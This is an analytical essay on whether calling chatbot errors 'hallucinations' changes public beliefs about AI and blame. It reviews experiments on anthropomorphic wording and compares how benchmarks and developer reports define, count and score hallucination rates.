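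A direct test would give two groups the same report of a chatbot's false answer, using "hallucination" in one version and "error", "fabrication" or "confabulation" in the other. A search found no such experiment. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, could be mistaken for one. It found that about 18% of reactions to a hallucination expressed distrust, compared with 9% for a factual error, but it compared different kinds of error rather than different names for the same error.

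The evidence concerns descriptions of AI as human-like in general. It mostly shows small effects or none, but studies haven't tested for effects on several of the beliefs that worry critics.

### The same articles with and without human terms

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the widest range of opinions. They recruited people in the United States who had no background in computer science, and analysed 815 responses after excluding participants who did badly on a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

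Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. For each technology, Hou and colleagues edited the same published articles into two versions. One version described the system as thinking, learning and deciding, while the other described it as processing data or as something people use. For example, one version stated that "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's answers.

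The word "hallucination" does not appear in any of the four edited texts. Hou and colleagues mention it only in their introduction, as an example of a term that critics dislike. Their texts on language models mostly cover how models learn and what they can do, with little about false answers. The results apply to "hallucinate" only if it affects readers much as "think" and "understand" do. It might not, because it names a fault rather than an ability.

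Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

### How to read the Bayes factors

Failing to find a statistically significant difference doesn't show that there is none, since the study may simply have been too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

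$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid H_0)}{p(\text{data} \mid H_1)}$$

Under $H_0$, the human-like wording makes no difference to how much people's answers change. Under $H_1$, it makes some difference $\delta$. Hou and colleagues represented the plausible sizes of $\delta$ with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the answer scale's width.

A value of 5 means that the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. How likely it is that the wording makes no difference also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no difference, and one above 10 is strong evidence. A value below one-third is evidence that the wording matters, and anything between one-third and 3 is inconclusive.

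| Question | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| Responsibility of the AI system | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Humans losing control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| AI will match doctors | 2.05 | 2.19 | 4.93 |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | 6.72 | 3.09 | 6.19 |
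| AI will match teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Would prefer AI to teachers | 3.68 | 5.99 | 5.87 |
| AI will replace experts | 4.35 | 2.87 | 4.90 |
| AI can substitute for human company | 2.44 | 3.63 | 3.82 |
| Average of the six questions on replacement | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Effect of AI on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen results favour no difference. For language models alone, seven do and the rest are inconclusive. Only the result for the question about teachers leans towards an effect, and it does so slightly.

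The combined figures can make the evidence look more consistent than it is. On the user's responsibility, the human-like wording shifted the average ranking slightly in opposite directions for language models and recommendation systems. The two shifts largely cancelled out, so two inconclusive values produced a fairly high combined one.

The results also depend on which effect sizes $H_1$ treats as plausible. When Hou and colleagues halved the standard deviation, only two of the seven results for language models stayed above 3, though none became evidence for an effect. The study is therefore good evidence against large immediate effects but much weaker evidence against small ones.

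### What the text on dangers changed

The articles on AI's dangers clearly changed some opinions. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times as probable if there was a real change as if there was none. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which could account for some of that fall. But the other four groups answered those same questions, and their confidence rose.

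Rankings of responsibility, one of the critics' main concerns, barely moved. The Bayes factors favoured no change for users (4.83) and developers (3.27), and the result for the AI system was inconclusive. The comparison text showed that reading could change opinions about AI's effect on society, but not that it could change whom people hold responsible. Opinions about responsibility may be stable, or ranking three parties may be too crude to detect a small shift. An article about a company's negligence would have been a better test of whether reading can change whom people blame.

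Hou and colleagues also tested whether human-like language spreads from what people read to what they write. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. For the texts on language models, they found strong evidence that the wording made no difference (Bayes factor 17.96). They also report "strong evidence" that the articles on dangers increased such phrases, but that Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

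### Dr. AI's bad advice

Research on accidents gives critics a better reason to expect wording to affect blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment in which a Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin and a tablecloth catches fire. Readers assigned her more blame and financial liability when they read that she "toppled the candle" than when they read that the candle toppled. Other researchers have replicated this result.

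Petersen and Almor tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They gave 122 students a short story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous cure for a cold puts several people in hospital and kills one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice, used what it "knew", and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, a company designed Dr. A.I. to give advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

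| Party | Average, agent version | Average, instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages are almost the same, but many students chose 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model suited to such uneven ratings. They found that the effect of the wording depended on experience with AI (p = 0.032). Students with less experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not. This fits the idea that people rely on a human-like description when they don't otherwise know how a system works. But the students' median rating of their own experience was only 10 out of 100, so even the "more experienced" ones were generally not experts.

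Petersen and Almor also concluded, on weak evidence, that the agent version made all students hold the company less responsible, which would support the charge that human-like language protects companies. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version. In their model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which normally means that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The wording may have pushed less and more experienced students in different directions.

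The agent version is relevant to the dispute over "hallucination" because it uses the plain word "error". If this version did lead some students to blame the AI, replacing "hallucinated" with "made an error" would leave the likely cause in place, because the program would still be the subject of the sentence. The experiment can't separate the effect of making the program the subject from the effect of the word "error", since the instrument version doesn't call the bad advice an error.

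### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

*The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) comes closest to an experiment on a single word. Some philosophers prefer "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI" because trust assumes goodwill, which a machine lacks. Dorsch and Deroy showed 478 people guidelines for either trustworthy or reliable AI, then asked them about three scenarios involving AI that assists drivers.

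Calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made no significant difference to blame, which averaged 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable" on a five-point scale. It also did not significantly change how far people held the AI accountable or how confident they would feel using it. Answers differed significantly on two of eight further questions about accepting the technology. When the AI was called "trustworthy", people thought it would be easier to learn to use (p = 0.048) and were more inclined to agree that such systems "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003).

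The second result is the kind of misunderstanding that critics predict, but the label may not have caused it. Shortly before answering, participants had read in the guidelines for trustworthy AI that it "should care about ethical norms". Similarly, a definition of "hallucination" could affect what readers believe more than the word itself does.

### Trust in products and reliance on answers

Bender helped run an earlier test of whether human-like language increases trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, described 16 invented products, including a drone, a tutor and a legal adviser. They showed 954 people pairs of similar products, one described in human-like language and one not, and asked which they would trust more or which would work better. When people chose for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the other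 2,441 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Inie and colleagues classed verbs such as "know" and "believe" as treating a machine as a thinker, and "hallucinate" would belong with them. In their first study, people preferred descriptions with verbs of this kind about 56% of the time, but all of those descriptions were of recommendation systems and personal assistants. The preference disappeared in a second study that used the same kind of language for tutors and shopping apps, so the products probably mattered more than the verbs. Age also made some difference, as people aged 61 to 65 clearly preferred human-like descriptions.

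A product description also differs from a report of a failure. If "hallucinate" misleads people about how much to trust a system, it probably does so as Bown described, by implying that the system is accurate the rest of the time. No question in these studies tested that belief.

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed 470 people one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video explained how a model predicts the next word, another presented models as useful tools, and the third presented them as companions. People who saw the companion video gave models an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale across 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, produced the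 same pattern.

This is the best evidence that a description can change what people believe about a machine's mind. But the videos differed in content as well as vocabulary, and a film about social connection gives viewers much more information than a single verb does. Although people who saw the companion video attributed more of a mind to the models, they reported less trust in the models' output than people who saw the tool video.

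In the second experiment, participants also answered factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta, which gave some wrong or self-contradictory answers. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But viewers of the video on word prediction agreed with self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. A brief explanation of how models work may therefore make readers more careful, and it has more support as a remedy than changing a word.

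Wording has a clearer effect when it appears in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. The phrases made people more cautious, even though critics could object that they make a program sound human.

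Seeing a mistake may also matter more than its name. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants said hallucinations had significantly reduced their trust, while 49% reported no change. Some had never heard of the problem and seem to have lost trust when they saw the survey's example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The survey didn't test whether the example would have had the same effect under another name.

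### What these results leave open

Hou and colleagues measured opinions after one sitting, but people encounter "hallucination" repeatedly over months or years. Almost 89% of their participants had already used chatbots, so reading a few more pages may have changed their impressions little. Repetition could strengthen a false impression, or people could stop noticing the metaphor. Chen and colleagues found that people credited models with somewhat weaker cognitive abilities in August 2025 than in November 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a steady increase in the belief that models are human-like, although growing familiarity with chatbots could have hidden such an increase.

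The studies also provide little evidence of how much people rely on particular answers outside the laboratory. Theta's questions had no serious consequences, and half of its answers contradicted themselves. A patient reading about a drug, or a lawyer with a deadline, might behave differently.

The effects on law and policy are even less certain. The participants were online volunteers and students, not judges, jurors or legislators. Judges hear arguments from both sides and apply legal rules, which should limit the influence of one word. But juries decide some cases on ordinary impressions of fault, and the experiment with Mrs Smith suggests that grammar can affect those impressions. Even a very small shift in public opinion might matter to a legislature deciding who should pay for a chatbot's mistakes.

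These experiments also included no questions about people who hallucinate, so psychiatrists' complaint that the word stigmatises patients remains untested.

### An experiment on the word itself

A direct test would give readers different versions of one news report about a chatbot that cited a nonexistent court case. Every version would explain what was wrong with the citation and then, in the same sentence of the report, call it "a hallucination", "a confabulation", "a fabrication" or "an error". Without that explanation, readers of "error" might imagine a smaller mistake, such as a wrong date. Half the readers of each version would also get a short account of how models predict text, to test whether that account changes readers' beliefs more than the choice of word does.

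The researchers would vary whether the chatbot or the company was the subject of the sentence separately from the vocabulary, because Petersen and Almor's story varied the two together. They would also need a comparison text that openly blamed the company. If that text didn't change the ratings of responsibility, finding no difference between the four words would mean very little.

The questions should match the critics' claims. Readers would say whether the chatbot perceives things, whether it usually checks its answers against the facts, and how much responsibility the company, the user and the program each bear. They would then decide whether to accept a series of chatbot answers, some false. Other questions would measure attitudes towards people who hallucinate, preferably without revealing the study's purpose.

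The experiment would have to be large. Chen and colleagues calculated that they needed 90 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, detecting a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 25 times as many, or 2,250 readers for each of the four words. To test repeated exposure, researchers could send some of these readers a weekly news summary that always used the same word, and question them again after several months.

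The answers might well support only part of the critics' case. If "hallucination" made readers more likely to think that chatbots perceive things, but no more likely to excuse the company or accept a false answer, the critics would be right that the word misleads people but wrong about the harm it does. If the word changed how readers assigned blame only when the chatbot was the subject of the sentence, editors would have a reason to change their grammar and keep the word.

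## Would a different term change how accuracy to sources is measured?

The choice of term matters to researchers even if it has no effect on newspaper readers, because researchers decide which errors to count. A new term could change the published figures and the ranking of models, but only if it led researchers to count different errors.

### From a summary to a score

Suppose that a model summarises an article, and a researcher wants to score how accurate the summary is to the article. The work has five steps:

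1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Choose the reference, such as the article or facts about the world.
3. Judge whether the reference supports each claim.
4. Decide how to treat claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, and cases where the model declined to answer.
5. Combine the judgements into one number.

Each step can change the result. "The court fined the company €2 million on Monday" could count as one claim or as three (that the court fined the company, how much, and when). If only the day is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 as one claim but 2 out of 3 as three. FActScore, a method that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reviews, breaks a text into "atomic facts" and checks each one against a knowledge base.

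Judging claims by hand is slow and expensive, so programs now do much of it. Some older programs count the words an output shares with a reference text. Malin and colleagues report that many researchers found this a poor guide to factual correctness. A good paraphrase may share few words with the reference text, while a sentence with one wrong name shares nearly all of them. Programs that compare overall meaning can also give a high score to two sentences that are about the same subject but state different facts.

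An entailment model is a program that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, it should test whether the article implies every claim in the summary. Malin and colleagues describe the reverse, checking whether the generated text implies the source, but a short summary can't imply everything in the article.

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge the claims. Malin and colleagues found that these judges commonly agree with human ratings more closely than other automatic methods do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* objects to "using a system that hallucinates to adjudicate hallucination" and recommends first checking the model's judgments against human ones.

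### Ten claims and five scores

Imagine that the summary contains ten claims of the following kinds.

| Kind of claim | Number | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and in the article | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats a mistake in the article | 1 | Yes | No |
| Correct, but not in the article | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contradicts the article | 1 | No | No |

If the article supports $s$ of the summary's $n$ claims, then

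$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s}{n}, \qquad \text{source-based hallucination rate} = \frac{n-s}{n} = 1 - \text{faithfulness}$$

In this example, faithfulness is 7/10 and the source-based hallucination rate is 3/10. Each figure is 1 minus the other. Renaming the hallucination rate the "confabulation rate" or the "unfaithfulness rate" would not change its value or the order of models ranked by it.

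The result does change when the researcher counts something else.

| What the researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that the article supports (faithfulness) | 7/10 |
| Claims that the article doesn't support | 3/10 |
| True claims (factuality) | 8/10 |
| False claims | 2/10 |
| Claims that contradict the article | 1/10 |

People could call three of these counts a hallucination rate. The rate is 3/10 under Ji and colleagues' source-based definition and 2/10 under the Cambridge Dictionary's definition, which covers false information. It is 1/10 under the four-part definition with the article as its reference world, because that definition doesn't count claims of unknown status. A researcher could also leave the two additions out of the calculation, which would raise faithfulness to 7/8.

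How uncertain claims are counted can reverse a ranking. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* lists February 2026 results from a test of medical answers, with separate rates for claims judged wrong ("refuted") and claims that could not be settled ("uncertain").

| Model | Refuted | Uncertain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-High | 2.37% | 2.78% | 5.15% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 2.45% | 2.07% | 4.52% |

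GPT-5.2-High ranks ahead of Baichuan-M3-235B, a Chinese medical model, if only refuted claims count as hallucinations, but the order reverses if uncertain claims count too. The gaps are small and might not appear in a second run, but the example shows that the decision to count uncertain claims, which most readers never hear about, can change which model ranks higher.

How the judgements are combined also affects the measured accuracy. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives two sets of figures from OpenAI's tests, in which an AI judge with web access checked answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations.

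| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Responses contain many claims, so a low error rate per claim can mean a much higher error rate per response. If a response made ten claims and each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the response would have nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one error. Apparent progress also depends on which rate is used. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the error rate fell by 47% per claim and by 34% per response.

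### A hundred questions and three hallucination rates

Models that answer questions can decline to answer, which raises a problem that rarely arises with summaries. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines the other 15.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 25/100 | 25% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 25/85 | 29% |
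| Questions the model didn't answer correctly | 25/40 | 62.5% |

Published measures use all three denominators. Anthropic reported results on a multilingual test of factual knowledge as shares of all questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrong and 55.2% with "Unsure". If the rest of its answers were correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer and 18% of those it didn't answer correctly.

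Google's FACTS benchmarks include a test of what models can recall without looking anything up. It reports both plain accuracy and "attempted accuracy", which leaves out the questions a model declined, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 55.8% and declined 13.3% of the questions, which implies an attempted accuracy of about 64% and an error rate of about 36% on the questions it tried. Kim and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, instead count how many of a model's failures to answer correctly were hallucinations.

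Each denominator can make a bad model look good or a good one look bad. If the error rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, a program that declines every question gets a perfect score of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a slightly more useful program, which answers questions using a stored list of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want to use it.

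If the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't answer correctly, a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer. The rate shows what a model tends to do when it lacks the right answer, but its name is misleading because many readers would take 62.5% to mean that most of the model's answers were false. "Share of failures that were wrong answers" is longer but much harder to misunderstand.

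### Scoring that makes guessing worthwhile

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mainly from OpenAI, keeps the word but proposes changing how tests are scored. It argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

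The paper examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10. Admitting ignorance could earn some credit there, though perhaps less than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

If the model from the previous example had to guess on the 15 questions it declined, it might get three right and 12 wrong. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%, moving it up the leaderboard, even though it would now give 37 wrong answers instead of 25.

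OpenAI's proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and penalise mistakes accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p > t$, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. The original model then scores 60 − 25 = 35, and the guessing version scores 63 − 37 = 26, which puts the more cautious version ahead. A target of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

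Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. The proposal goes further by telling the model the target and building the penalty into the main benchmarks that developers compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the prominent tests still rewarded guessing.

Instructions alone may not stop a model from guessing if it has learned to guess. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

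This argument concerns questions without a source, but the same scoring could apply to summaries. A test could penalise an unsupported claim more heavily than a missing one, so that a model would score better by omitting a doubtful detail. The test would then need a way to stop models from writing almost nothing, just as a question-answering test has to deal with a model that declines every question.

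### What human judges looked for

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use people to measure hallucination. It covers 61 papers, selected from 12,418 published between 2019 and 2024. These papers describe 64 evaluations, almost half of which dealt with summaries.

Most evaluations compared the output with its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the judges had checked the output against. A reader of those 11 can't tell whether the judges would have accepted a summary that added someone's correct job title when the source didn't mention it.

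Five evaluations had no definition of hallucination, and some definitions were hard to apply. Under one, judges were to give a score of 0 for "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 for gibberish or even one incorrect thing. Another, for hospital discharge documents, counted both incorrect and missing information as hallucination if it could lead to errors in later treatment.

The reports also omitted much of what a reader would need to judge the results. In 27 cases the researchers did not report how far the judges agreed, and only six gave the judges examples to guide them. Schmidtová and colleagues ask researchers to specify the reference, whether a claim must contradict it or merely lack support from it to count as an error, and how many kinds of error they distinguish. Two teams that followed this advice could compare their results even if one wrote "hallucination" and the other wrote "unfaithfulness".

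### Confident errors and admitted doubt

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues audited a different group of papers and sorted them by what "hallucination" meant in each. The 91 papers were about text, had the word in their titles, and came from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025.

| What counted as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
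| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

Only about a fifth of these papers used the word for inaccuracy to a source, whereas most of the human evaluations did. The two groups covered different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

Sorting the papers required some judgement. The audit places *HalluLens* among the papers that count any factual error, although Bang and colleagues deliberately separated hallucination from factuality in that paper.

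Kim and colleagues focused more on uncertainty than on sources. They think a wrong answer is a hallucination only if the model states it without expressing doubt, because users know to check an answer when the model expresses doubt. Before revealing their hypotheses, they surveyed 24 people who were first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

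To find out how much the distinction matters, they asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia and other factual questions, and repeated the test described earlier with up to 30 paraphrases of each question. If at least one attempt corrects the error, they call it a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, unless the model expresses doubt at least once, in which case they label the result "expressed uncertainty". They count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty.

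They labelled the failures twice. The second time, they added an instruction for the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| Label | Without the added instruction | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The share of failures counted as hallucinations fell from 98% to 68%, although the models were the same. One sentence in the instructions and a rule for counting doubt therefore had a large effect on the figure.

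The paper's rule is flawed, however, because it labels the question rather than the answer a user saw. If a model first gave a confident falsehood and then said "I don't know" to one of the rephrasings, the result would be labeled "expressed uncertainty", even though the first answer contained no warning. Conversely, under the paper's formal definition, a model that first declines and later answers a paraphrase correctly has produced a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. Neither result fits the paper's reason for making the distinction, which was that users get a warning when a model expresses uncertainty but not when it hallucinates.

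The labels were fairly stable. Using about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same results as using 30, with an agreement score of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the answer.

They then used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as hedged wording, inconsistent answers or patterns inside the model. The table shows the average results for these seven.

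| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without the added instruction | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, with the added instruction | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, without it | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with it | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The detectors were best at catching answers where the model had already expressed doubt, which users need the least help spotting. They missed half of the confabulations that remained when the model was allowed to answer "I don't know". A single detection rate would not show this difference, because a detector could score well mainly by flagging doubt the model had already expressed.

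The 50.4% average has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some detectors missed far fewer confabulations than others. Methods that read patterns inside the model detected confabulations better than methods that looked for hedged wording, because a confident wrong answer contains no hedges. Confabulations were harder to correct than to detect. Methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed about 20% of them, while the other methods fixed almost none.

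The experiment used small models and questions without a source document, so the percentages may not apply to summaries or to today's leading models. But it shows that splitting one error rate into several can change researchers' conclusions about which methods work. Kim and colleagues would have found the same gap whatever they had named the labels.

### What current benchmarks and model reports count

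Google's benchmark for accuracy to a source is named FACTS Grounding, but its result is called a "Factuality score", which suggests a different property. Each test gives a model a document and a request, and three language models act as judges. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the judges first reject responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports the rest. The score is the average over 1,719 examples.

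This is mainly a test of faithfulness, as Maynez and colleagues defined it. Google has since added tests that use other references. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* reports that the company now distinguishes "contextual factuality", which depends on supplied data, from "world knowledge factuality". This distinction removes the ambiguity, although "contextual factuality" is another name for faithfulness.

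In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on grounding, give or take 2.1 points. The other 31% is the share of responses that failed, not the share of statements that were false. A response can fail because it doesn't answer the request, or because it makes a statement that the document doesn't support, even if that statement is true.

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, calls a similar property "hallucination". The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* describes Vectara's leaderboard, which uses a trained classifier to find information in a summary that isn't in the source text. The best model in 2025 had a rate of about 0.6%. The large gap between this and Google's 69% may not reflect a difference in quality, because the tests used different tasks, judges and rules. The same article reports a hallucination rate of around 33% for OpenAI's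 o3 on PersonQA, a test of questions about people. A reader who sees only "hallucination rate" can't tell that 0.6% and 33% measure different things.

Developers' own reports are often less specific than the benchmarks. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer "hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. It also claimed 37.3% fewer "inaccurate claims" in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The two terms might reflect different definitions or only different sets of prompts. Without the starting rate, a 52.5% cut could mean a fall from 4% to 1.9% or from 40% to 19%.

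Renaming OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark would not have added any detail about it to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which the company published in September 2026. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind the benchmark, not even the number of test items.

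Anthropic reported in its June 2026 document on Claude Sonnet 5 that "hallucination and sycophancy are also markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Its report on Mythos Preview was more detailed and separated "factual" from "input" hallucinations, a division similar to that between factuality and faithfulness.

Google published less. According to CCStartup, its November 2025 document on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned hallucinations only once, as a known limitation. Werth reported in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* that the company later declined to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinates.

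In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. Journalists judged accuracy and sourcing separately, along with other qualities. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. An answer that was right but credited the wrong article would count as a sourcing problem, so the journalists didn't have to decide whether to call it a hallucination.

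| Measure | Name of the result | What the judges compare the output with | What they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Factuality score | Supplied document | Responses |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Hallucination rate | Source text | Summaries |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2 | Incorrect claims, and responses with a major error | Information on the web | Claims and responses |
| Anthropic's multilingual test | Incorrect rate | Known answers | Questions |
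| Broadcasters' study | Significant issues | The news and the cited sources | Answers |

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard have the most similar references in this table, but their names suggest that the first measures truth and the second something psychological.

### Whether words steer what people measure

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* takes the criticisms of "hallucination" seriously but points out that the measurement problem remains, because people still encounter confident falsehoods under any name. It also notes that every category in the usual schemes depends on how an output relates to a reference. On this view, the name is a matter of taste, but authors should state their reference and scoring rule.

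The mathematics in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* supports this view. If the training data contains only valid statements, the paper's lower limit on a model's error rate after the first stage of training is the same whether a hallucination is defined as a plausible falsehood or as a statement with no basis in that data. Sui and colleagues' paper on confabulation also supports this view. It changed the name, but Kim and colleagues' audit still grouped it with the papers that count any factual error, which was the largest group.

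Critics could reply that a word affects which questions researchers think to ask. The best evidence for this is the work on bullshit, where Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth led Liang and colleagues to devise the Bullshit Index and to count misleading but true statements. Someone looking for hallucinations or unfaithful claims would have had little reason to do either. Similarly, an interest in confabulation led Sui and colleagues to measure how story-like false replies were.

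These examples show that a new word can lead to new measures, but not that it changes existing measures of accuracy to sources, which neither project tried to improve. The word "hallucination" might also lead researchers to overlook omissions, because it suggests the presence of something false. The evaluation of hospital documents counted missing information anyway, but that is only one case.

The existing audits can't show whether the choice of term affects how accuracy is measured. Kim and colleagues included only papers with "hallucination" in the title, while Schmidtová and colleagues searched for "hallucination" and "confabulation". Neither group compared these papers with similar ones that used only "faithfulness". A better test would compare the references chosen in papers that use each term but cover the same task and years. If researchers who evaluate summaries nearly always check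 them against the article, whichever term they use, the choice of reference probably depends on the task and has little to do with the term.

Human evaluations of "hallucination" already use different references. Researchers who studied summaries mostly used the source text, while those who studied question answering used a wider variety. Changing the word doesn't guarantee clarity, since Malin and colleagues' definition of "faithfulness" allows two different references.

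Requiring authors to explain their methods would address the problem more directly than a new term, but such requirements have had mixed results. Several major conferences use a checklist that asks for the full instructions given to human judges. Schmidtová and colleagues found that 14 of 47 papers from venues using the checklist still left out those instructions. If some authors ignore an explicit request, a new term is unlikely to persuade them.

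A term could affect measurement more if it named the source that the output is checked against. An author who reports the "share of claims that the article doesn't support" has to identify that source, even if nobody enforces a checklist. The terms "hallucination rate", "confabulation rate" and "faithfulness score" don't identify it.
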